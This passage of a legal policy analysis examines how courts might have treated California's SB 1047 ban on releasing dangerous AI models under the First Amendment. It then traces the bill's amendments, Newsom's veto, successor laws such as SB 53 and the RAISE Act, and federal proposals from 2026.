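Opponents would naturally start with the bill's definition of critical harm, because an official would have to read a model's answers to apply its clauses on "precise instructions" and publicly accessible information. Under *Reed*, the case about the town's sign code, some rules that define speech by its "function or purpose" are also content-based. In *TikTok*, the Court gave the ban on material support for terrorists as an example of such a rule.

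Opponents could also use *TikTok* to argue that SB 1047 was content-based. The Court found the TikTok law content-neutral partly because the company could not escape it by changing what appeared on the platform. A developer could have escaped SB 1047's release ban by retraining its model until it no longer explained how to make a nerve agent. Developers could also have met the duty to install safeguards by changing what a model said, since a common safeguard is to train a language model to refuse certain questions.

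California would have relied on *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), a case about billboards. Austin allowed businesses to put digital signs on their own premises but not to digitise signs that advertised something elsewhere. An inspector had to read a sign to know which rule applied, and an appeals court held that this alone made the rule content-based. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that governments have long regulated solicitation, which nobody can identify without reading or hearing it. She added that a rule can consider the function of speech without being content-based, unless function is a proxy for subject matter.

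The state could have built on this by describing its rule as one about capability. SB 1047 did not restrict discussion of viruses, power grids or explosives. A model could have explained all of these subjects, and the ban would have applied only if the model would cause or materially enable a catastrophe. The ban would also have covered a model that broke into a power grid without producing any text for people to read.

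This argument works well for the model that breaks in but less well for the one that explains how to. In *Austin*, the message mattered only because it revealed where the advertised business was, and Sotomayor called the rule "content-agnostic". But instructions for an attack are dangerous because of what they teach. Three justices, all still on the Court, thought that even Austin's rule was content-based. Thomas (2022), in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin, LLC*, wrote for himself, Neil Gorsuch and Barrett that a rule is content-based if it draws distinctions based on a speaker's message.

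The state might also have relied on the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Texas required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. Adults have a right to see much of that material, but minors do not. The Court held, six to three, that the age check regulated unprotected activity and burdened adults only incidentally, so intermediate scrutiny applied. California could have argued that instructions for mass murder are also unprotected and that any effect of the bill on a model's other answers would be incidental.

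The analogy has two weaknesses. General technical information isn't usually unprotected just because a criminal might use it. The Court also stressed that adults could still see everything after proving their age, and it distinguished earlier cases that applied strict scrutiny to outright bans. SB 1047 would have kept a dangerous model's weights from everybody, including people who wanted help with poetry. The state's best reply is that the developer could have offered that help through a supervised service. This is closer to an age check, but only if a court considers access to a service an adequate substitute for having the weights.

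On the opponents' premises, the release ban was probably content-based where the danger came from a model's explanations and content-neutral where it came from the model's own actions. In *TikTok*, the justices didn't decide what a court should do when a law has both kinds of justification, because they were satisfied that Congress would have passed the law to stop China from collecting Americans' data, whatever Congress thought about the videos. We can be less sure that California's legislature would have passed the release ban only to stop models from acting on their own. Its findings mention "enabling the creation and the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction", and a language model would do that largely by giving advice.

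### Applying *O'Brien*

If the court had found the ban content-neutral, it would have applied the four-part test from *O'Brien*, the draft card case.

The first part is whether the government has the power to act. States may protect their residents from physical harm, so California would have met this requirement. Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that the bill burdened interstate commerce would have been a separate claim. If it had succeeded, a court could have struck down the bill without ruling on speech.

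The state must also show that the law furthers an important or substantial interest. Preventing mass casualties easily qualifies. As Salib and colleagues observed, the Supreme Court has accepted far more modest aims, such as preserving access to broadcast television. The state would have had a harder time showing that the danger was real and that the ban would reduce it. Opponents could have pointed out that someone who was denied an American model might download a comparable foreign one.

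The third part requires that the interest be unrelated to suppressing expression. The state had a good argument for weights, because it wanted to keep a capability out of terrorists' hands regardless of what opinions the model expressed. The argument is weaker for written instructions, because the harm occurs only after somebody reads them. A judge troubled by this would have applied strict scrutiny instead.

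The last part of the *O'Brien* test requires that a law restrict expression no more than is essential, but the Court now reads this fairly generously. In *TikTok*, it was enough that the government would achieve its aim less effectively without the law and that the law did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The company proposed milder measures, including disclosure rules and limits on sharing data, but the Court replied that the government has latitude to choose. The justices also noted that the law was a "conditional ban" that would end if the parent company sold the platform.

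SB 1047's release ban was similarly conditional, since a developer could have published the model after reducing the risk. Even under the ban, the developer could have published a paper on its methods and sold supervised access to the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's requirements "not onerous" because they affected only models that cost over $100 million to train. That threshold would have limited the number of companies affected, but nervous lawyers at those companies might still have kept safe models private.

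Salib and colleagues could imagine a version of the June bill failing even this lenient test, for example if officials rejected every developer's safety certificate without reading it. But under the final text, officials would have had no certificates to reject. The release ban would probably have passed intermediate scrutiny if the state had enough evidence.

### The evidence of danger

The federal government defended the TikTok law with a long record. A president had issued orders against the company in 2020, officials had negotiated with it through 2021 and 2022, and a House committee had described the risks in a report. Nobody proved that China had used TikTok's data against Americans, but the Court accepted Congress's prediction that it might, because this was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, including China's long effort to gather data on Americans.

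California's record was much thinner. The Legislature devoted one sentence of its findings to danger, stating cautiously that without proper human control, future AI "may also have the potential" to create novel threats to public safety. It cited no incident or experiment in the findings.

The best-known experiments of early 2024 would not have helped the state much. In January, OpenAI reported a trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on tasks related to making a biological threat, some with the internet alone and some with GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, reported the same month that teams planning a mock biological attack did no better with a language model than without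 one. Both studies tested models well below SB 1047's threshold, so they showed little about the models the bill would have covered, whose risks the legislature was predicting.

The evidence grew in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. In June, a group of experts whom Governor Newsom had appointed after the veto, led by Fei-Fei Li and two others, concluded that the evidence of weapons risk had grown since their March draft. They wrote that the companies' own reports revealed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories", as quoted in *What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Li had criticized SB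 1047, which would have made the finding more persuasive in court.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Most of the attempts failed, and the campaign fell far short of the bill's definition of critical harm. But it was evidence of a model conducting cyberattacks, the part of that definition least connected with speech.

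A court could probably have considered this later evidence. In the *Turner* litigation of the 1990s, over a federal law that made cable companies carry local television stations, the Supreme Court considered both what Congress had known and evidence the parties gathered for the lawsuit. A developer challenging the bill might therefore have had to explain why its own safety report did not justify the law. Its lawyers would have replied that a company that "could not rule out" a danger has not found one. Under intermediate scrutiny, a judge could still treat such a report as support for a reasonable prediction of harm.

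The argument for acting on a prediction is that proof may come too late. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that if AI capabilities jumped suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the harm. A legislature may reasonably accept this argument, but courts give it less weight when they apply strict scrutiny.

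### Applying strict scrutiny

In *Paxton*, the U.S. Supreme Court counted only one law that had triggered strict scrutiny in a free speech case and survived, the ban on material support for terrorists in *Holder*. In a footnote, it explained why it did not count a possible second case, about judges who ask for campaign donations. It called *Holder* unusual because the Court had deferred to the federal executive on national security and foreign affairs. California could not have claimed the same deference. In *Brown*, the case over California's video game law, the Court refused to defer to the legislature's reading of disputed psychological studies.

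Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest. The bill also covered cyberattacks that caused $500 million of damage without killing anyone, and a court might have called the interest in preventing those attacks important but not compelling.

The obvious less restrictive alternative is to punish the people who misuse a model. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a radio host had broadcast a phone call that someone else had illegally intercepted and recorded. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected him, reasoning that the normal way to deter unlawful conduct is to punish the person who commits it. Opponents of SB 1047 could have cited Wiener's own assurance that existing law already let victims sue developers. They could also have proposed requiring synthetic DNA manufacturers to screen their customers, which would guard against engineered viruses without restricting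 publication.

California would have answered that these measures fail in the cases that matter most. A person planning mass murder may not fear prison, and prosecuting them afterwards doesn't undo the deaths. Gorsuch reasoned similarly in *TikTok*, where he thought criminal penalties would do little to deter Chinese agents. Screening DNA orders would not stop a chemical weapon or an attack on the power grid. But under strict scrutiny the state must prove that the alternatives would not work as well, and the legislature had left little record of comparing them.

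Opponents would also have argued that the bill covered too little. Under intermediate scrutiny, a legislature may address a problem one part at a time, but under strict scrutiny, a large gap in coverage suggests that the state is not pursuing the aim it claims. SB 1047 would have let a developer publish a model that cost $90 million to train, even though it could have been just as dangerous as one that cost $110 million. Starting in 2027, state officials could have changed the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered the dollar threshold.

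The exclusion for public information did not apply when the only other sources were covered models or their derivatives. If one company had already published a covered model that explained a dangerous method, the bill could still have barred a second company from publishing another that explained the same thing, even though the second release would have added little danger. A judge could have avoided this result by finding that the second model did not materially enable the harm.

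The state's best argument that the ban was narrowly tailored was that it applied to one model at a time. To enforce it, the Attorney General would have had to prove that a particular model posed an unreasonable risk. If the evidence had been a developer's own finding that cheap fine-tuning made its model help with a biological weapon, the thin legislative findings would have mattered less, and few judges would have wanted to order the state to allow the release. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in her *Paxton* dissent that strict scrutiny is "highly rigorous but not fatal", and a law might pass it in a case like this.

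If the opponents' premises are right, the ban would probably have failed for models whose instructions threatened only property, but it had a fair chance of surviving for models that could teach someone how to kill thousands of people.

### If the drafters are right

If weights are not expression and a model's answers are nobody's speech, then the release ban regulates a dangerous product and needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. Under that test, a court upholds a law if it can conceive of facts that would justify it, so even the single cautious sentence in the bill's findings would have been enough.

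The case might not have been so simple, because people use these models to write. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has been inconsistent about laws that mainly regulate conduct and burden speech incidentally, sometimes applying intermediate scrutiny and sometimes a test close to rational basis. A cautious trial judge could have followed *TikTok*, assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the ban under intermediate scrutiny. The state's victory would then have been more durable, because an appeals court could have affirmed the result even if it disagreed about whether the First Amendment covers weights.

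### The likely result for each duty

In the table, "settled" means existing Supreme Court decisions leave little doubt about the outcome, and "prediction" means a judge would have had to extend those decisions to new facts.

| Duty or power | Opponents' classification and test | Drafters' classification and test | Likely result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the model against theft | Burden on a speaker; intermediate at most | Conduct; rational connection | Upheld | Settled |
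| Be able to shut the model down | Burden on a speaker; intermediate | Conduct; rational connection | Upheld, unless an official used it to silence a model | Settled for the capability itself |
| Identify large computing customers | Burden on the tools of speech; intermediate at most | Business regulation; rational connection | Upheld | Settled |
| Write and follow a safety protocol | Control over making speech; intermediate, or strict if the state objects to training data | Conduct with incidental paperwork; rational connection | Upheld in general | Prediction |
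| Publish the protocol and audit reports | Compelled speech; possibly strict | Factual disclosure; a milder test | Uncertain, and separate from the status of weights | Prediction |
| Test before release and keep records | Burden on publishing; intermediate or strict | Product testing; rational connection | Upheld | Prediction |
| Install safeguards | Forced change to a model's answers; strict | Product safety; rational connection or intermediate | Upheld unless answers are speech | Prediction |
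| Withhold a model that could itself carry out an attack | Content-neutral limit on publishing; intermediate | Product safety; rational connection | Upheld | Prediction |
| Withhold a model that could explain how to carry out an attack | Content-based ban; strict | Product safety; rational connection or intermediate | Upheld if weights and answers are not speech; otherwise doubtful for property damage, with a fair chance for mass casualties | Prediction |
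| Injunction before release | Prior restraint; presumed invalid | Order against a dangerous product; ordinary rules for injunctions | Depends on whether weights are speech | Prediction |

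## Did the speech objection affect the bill, its veto or the laws that followed?

There is no good evidence that it did. The people who explained the August 2024 amendments gave other reasons for them, and Governor Newsom's veto message did not mention speech. California and New York have since adopted laws on the largest AI models, but these laws do not ban any release, so opponents have had no state release ban to challenge. The speech dispute could return through Congress, where several proposals from autumn 2026 would let the federal government block a model.

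### Who asked for the August amendments?

Anthropic had the clearest influence. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would commit to supporting SB 1047 only if the legislature made a long list of changes. It wanted the state to stop prescribing precautions and instead make developers share liability for a catastrophe if a defect in their safety protocol had contributed to it. The company argued that AI safety was too new a science for officials to know which precautions work. Its own executives had spent months drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

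Wiener amended the bill on 15 August and said that he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

The most detailed explanation of the changes is Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, listed nineteen changes and did not give free speech as the reason for any of them. The table matches the main changes to the parties known to have asked for them or complained about the earlier text.

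| Change | Who had asked or complained | Calvin's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | Anthropic | Stakeholders worried about institutional overhead |
| No financial penalty without harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic, which would have kept penalties for lying about a protocol or failing to adopt one | Concern about premature enforcement |
| No perjury clause | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic | The bill would create no new criminal liability |
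| "Reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" | Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic | Developers cannot foresee every harm, and injury law already uses the standard |
| $10 million floor for fine-tuned models | Anthropic, which proposed $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever was greater | Protection for open-source developers |
| Specific tests recorded before release, not before training | Anthropic | Testing is iterative, so developers may not be able to specify it in advance |
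| Deletion of a model no longer a listed remedy | Anthropic, which proposed locking the weights away instead | Simpler rules, closer to existing California law |
| Redacted protocols published | Anthropic | The division that would have received them no longer existed |

Anthropic came closest to a free speech argument when it warned that the Frontier Model Division would have "very wide latitude" and might harm developers because of "its opinions or political agenda". Judge Fletcher had objected to similar discretion over encryption in *Bernstein* because she worried that officials would censor scientists. Anthropic was worried instead about unpredictable rules that would hurt start-ups and slow innovation. It also objected to deleting models on property grounds, because deletion could destroy something that had taken enormous time and money to build.

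Some of the August changes made the bill more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, which is further evidence that the speech objection did not guide the amendments. The bill now required developers to publish their protocols, as Anthropic had asked, and this created a compelled speech problem that private filing with a state agency would have made less serious. The legislature also loosened the conditions for an injunction, the remedy most likely to be challenged as a prior restraint. Calvin wrote that an injunction would still require a threat of irreparable injury, but this was only partly reassuring because the presumption in *IT Corp.* favours public bodies.

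The third change narrowed the exclusion for public information. Calvin explained that a catastrophe would now count if a model had caused it by expertly combining obscure virology papers. Opponents who considered a model's answers speech could have objected that the state was now penalizing a developer for what people learned through its model from published science.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the one it wanted, and that the benefits now probably outweighed the costs. It was still concerned about the injunction power, which it called "a vector for overreach", because the state could use it before any harm had occurred. The legislature had also rejected several of its requests, including one to extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

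The practical complaints about open source did have some effect. Calvin said the $10 million floor would protect people who modify open models, and that moving the planned public computing cluster to the University of California would support open-source research. Wiener said he had made earlier changes for the open-source community because it was "an important source of innovation", a reason that does not depend on a right to publish model weights.

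### What the governor objected to

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) mainly criticised how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

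Newsom's other main objection was that the bill was not based on an empirical study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He pointed to work under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own administration. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe to act, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

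Newsom did not mention the First Amendment, free speech, code, model weights or open source in his veto message. He used the phrase "intellectual freedom" once, to explain why so many leading AI companies were in California. He also did not adopt Andreessen Horowitz's argument that the bill unlawfully burdened interstate trade.

Newsom's focus on how people use a model resembles Jeremy Howard's proposal to regulate deployment instead of release, which would have avoided most of the constitutional problem. But Newsom focused on use because he argued that context is a better guide to danger than size. His complaint about smaller models conflicts with the speech objection, since a law that covered cheaper models would restrict many more people who publish weights, including university researchers.

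Newsom's veto message may not include everything that influenced him, and someone, perhaps from NetChoice or TechFreedom, may have raised the speech objection with him privately. But Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, did not think the veto was about speech either. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he summarised Newsom as saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

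### What happened to the release ban in later laws?

Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the June 2025 report by Newsom's expert group. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 53 was narrower than SB 1047 and relied on transparency. It required large developers to publish a safety protocol and, for each new model, a report on the risks they had found and what they had done about them. The state set no standard for the protocols to meet.

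SB 53 did not ban the release of models. Under its July 2025 text, a developer that released a model despite a catastrophic risk would have to publish its reasons and any limits in the tests it had relied on. Under SB 1047, that release would have been illegal if the risk was unreasonable. The shutdown rule also became a disclosure rule, so a developer that controlled its model would have to disclose whether it could shut the model down, but would not have to be able to do so. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the final law does not ban release either.

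The committee attributed this approach to the expert group's report, not to the First Amendment. The report compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer, and argued that the public needed to see what developers knew about their models. The committee also noted that developers already published some of this information when they released a model, but the level of detail varied widely.

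New York came closer to enacting a release ban. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed both houses of the legislature in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, and the rewritten version dropped the ban. Hochul said the aim was a common standard with California. That aim is enough to explain the change without assuming that anyone feared a First Amendment lawsuit.

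There has therefore been no state law like SB 1047's release clause to challenge. In Colorado, xAI did argue in court that training is speech, but it was challenging a law on discrimination.

The laws that states did pass mostly require developers to publish information rather than forbid them to publish models, so litigation has turned to compelled disclosure. The leading case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that a trial judge refused to block the law on 4 March 2026, and that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November.

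### The federal proposals of 2026

The idea of blocking dangerous models has come back in Congress. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

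On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

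This is close to what Anthropic wanted from California in 2024, when it accepted that the state might act before harm occurred if a catastrophe was imminent. It would also be easier to defend against a charge of prior restraint than the injunction power in SB 1047, because the government has to prove to a judge that the danger is imminent.

But the same condition could make the power hard to use. The company in the earlier example wants to publish a model whose safeguards could be removed with $45,000 of fine-tuning. Under SB 1047, California would have needed to show that the risk was unreasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would also have to show that the harm was imminent, which might be impossible until someone was known to be planning an attack, and by then the weights could already be public.

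The critics Stanciuc reported on thought the draft was too weak, not that it restricted speech. Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer objected that blocking a model would be much harder under it than under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. He also complained that outside evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Calvin, who had explained the SB 1047 amendments in 2024 and was now general counsel at Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic admitted that its provision on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

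Stronger proposals followed within weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three on 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from three House members, and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

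Schiff's MONITOR Act would raise the speech question most directly, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Chamber of Progress's charge of prior restraint against SB 1047 would be much stronger against this bill, if weights or a model's answers count as speech. A court might then test the approval process against the *Freedman* requirements.

Andreessen Horowitz's claim about interstate commerce would not work against a federal law, so opponents would have to rely more on other claims, including free speech. The government could also ask for the deference on national security that it received in *Holder*.

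Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases. A developer might therefore be able to raise the free speech claim before Congress passes anything, by arguing that officials were censoring it informally, as in *Bantam Books*. But it would have to sue the government whose approval it wanted for its next model.
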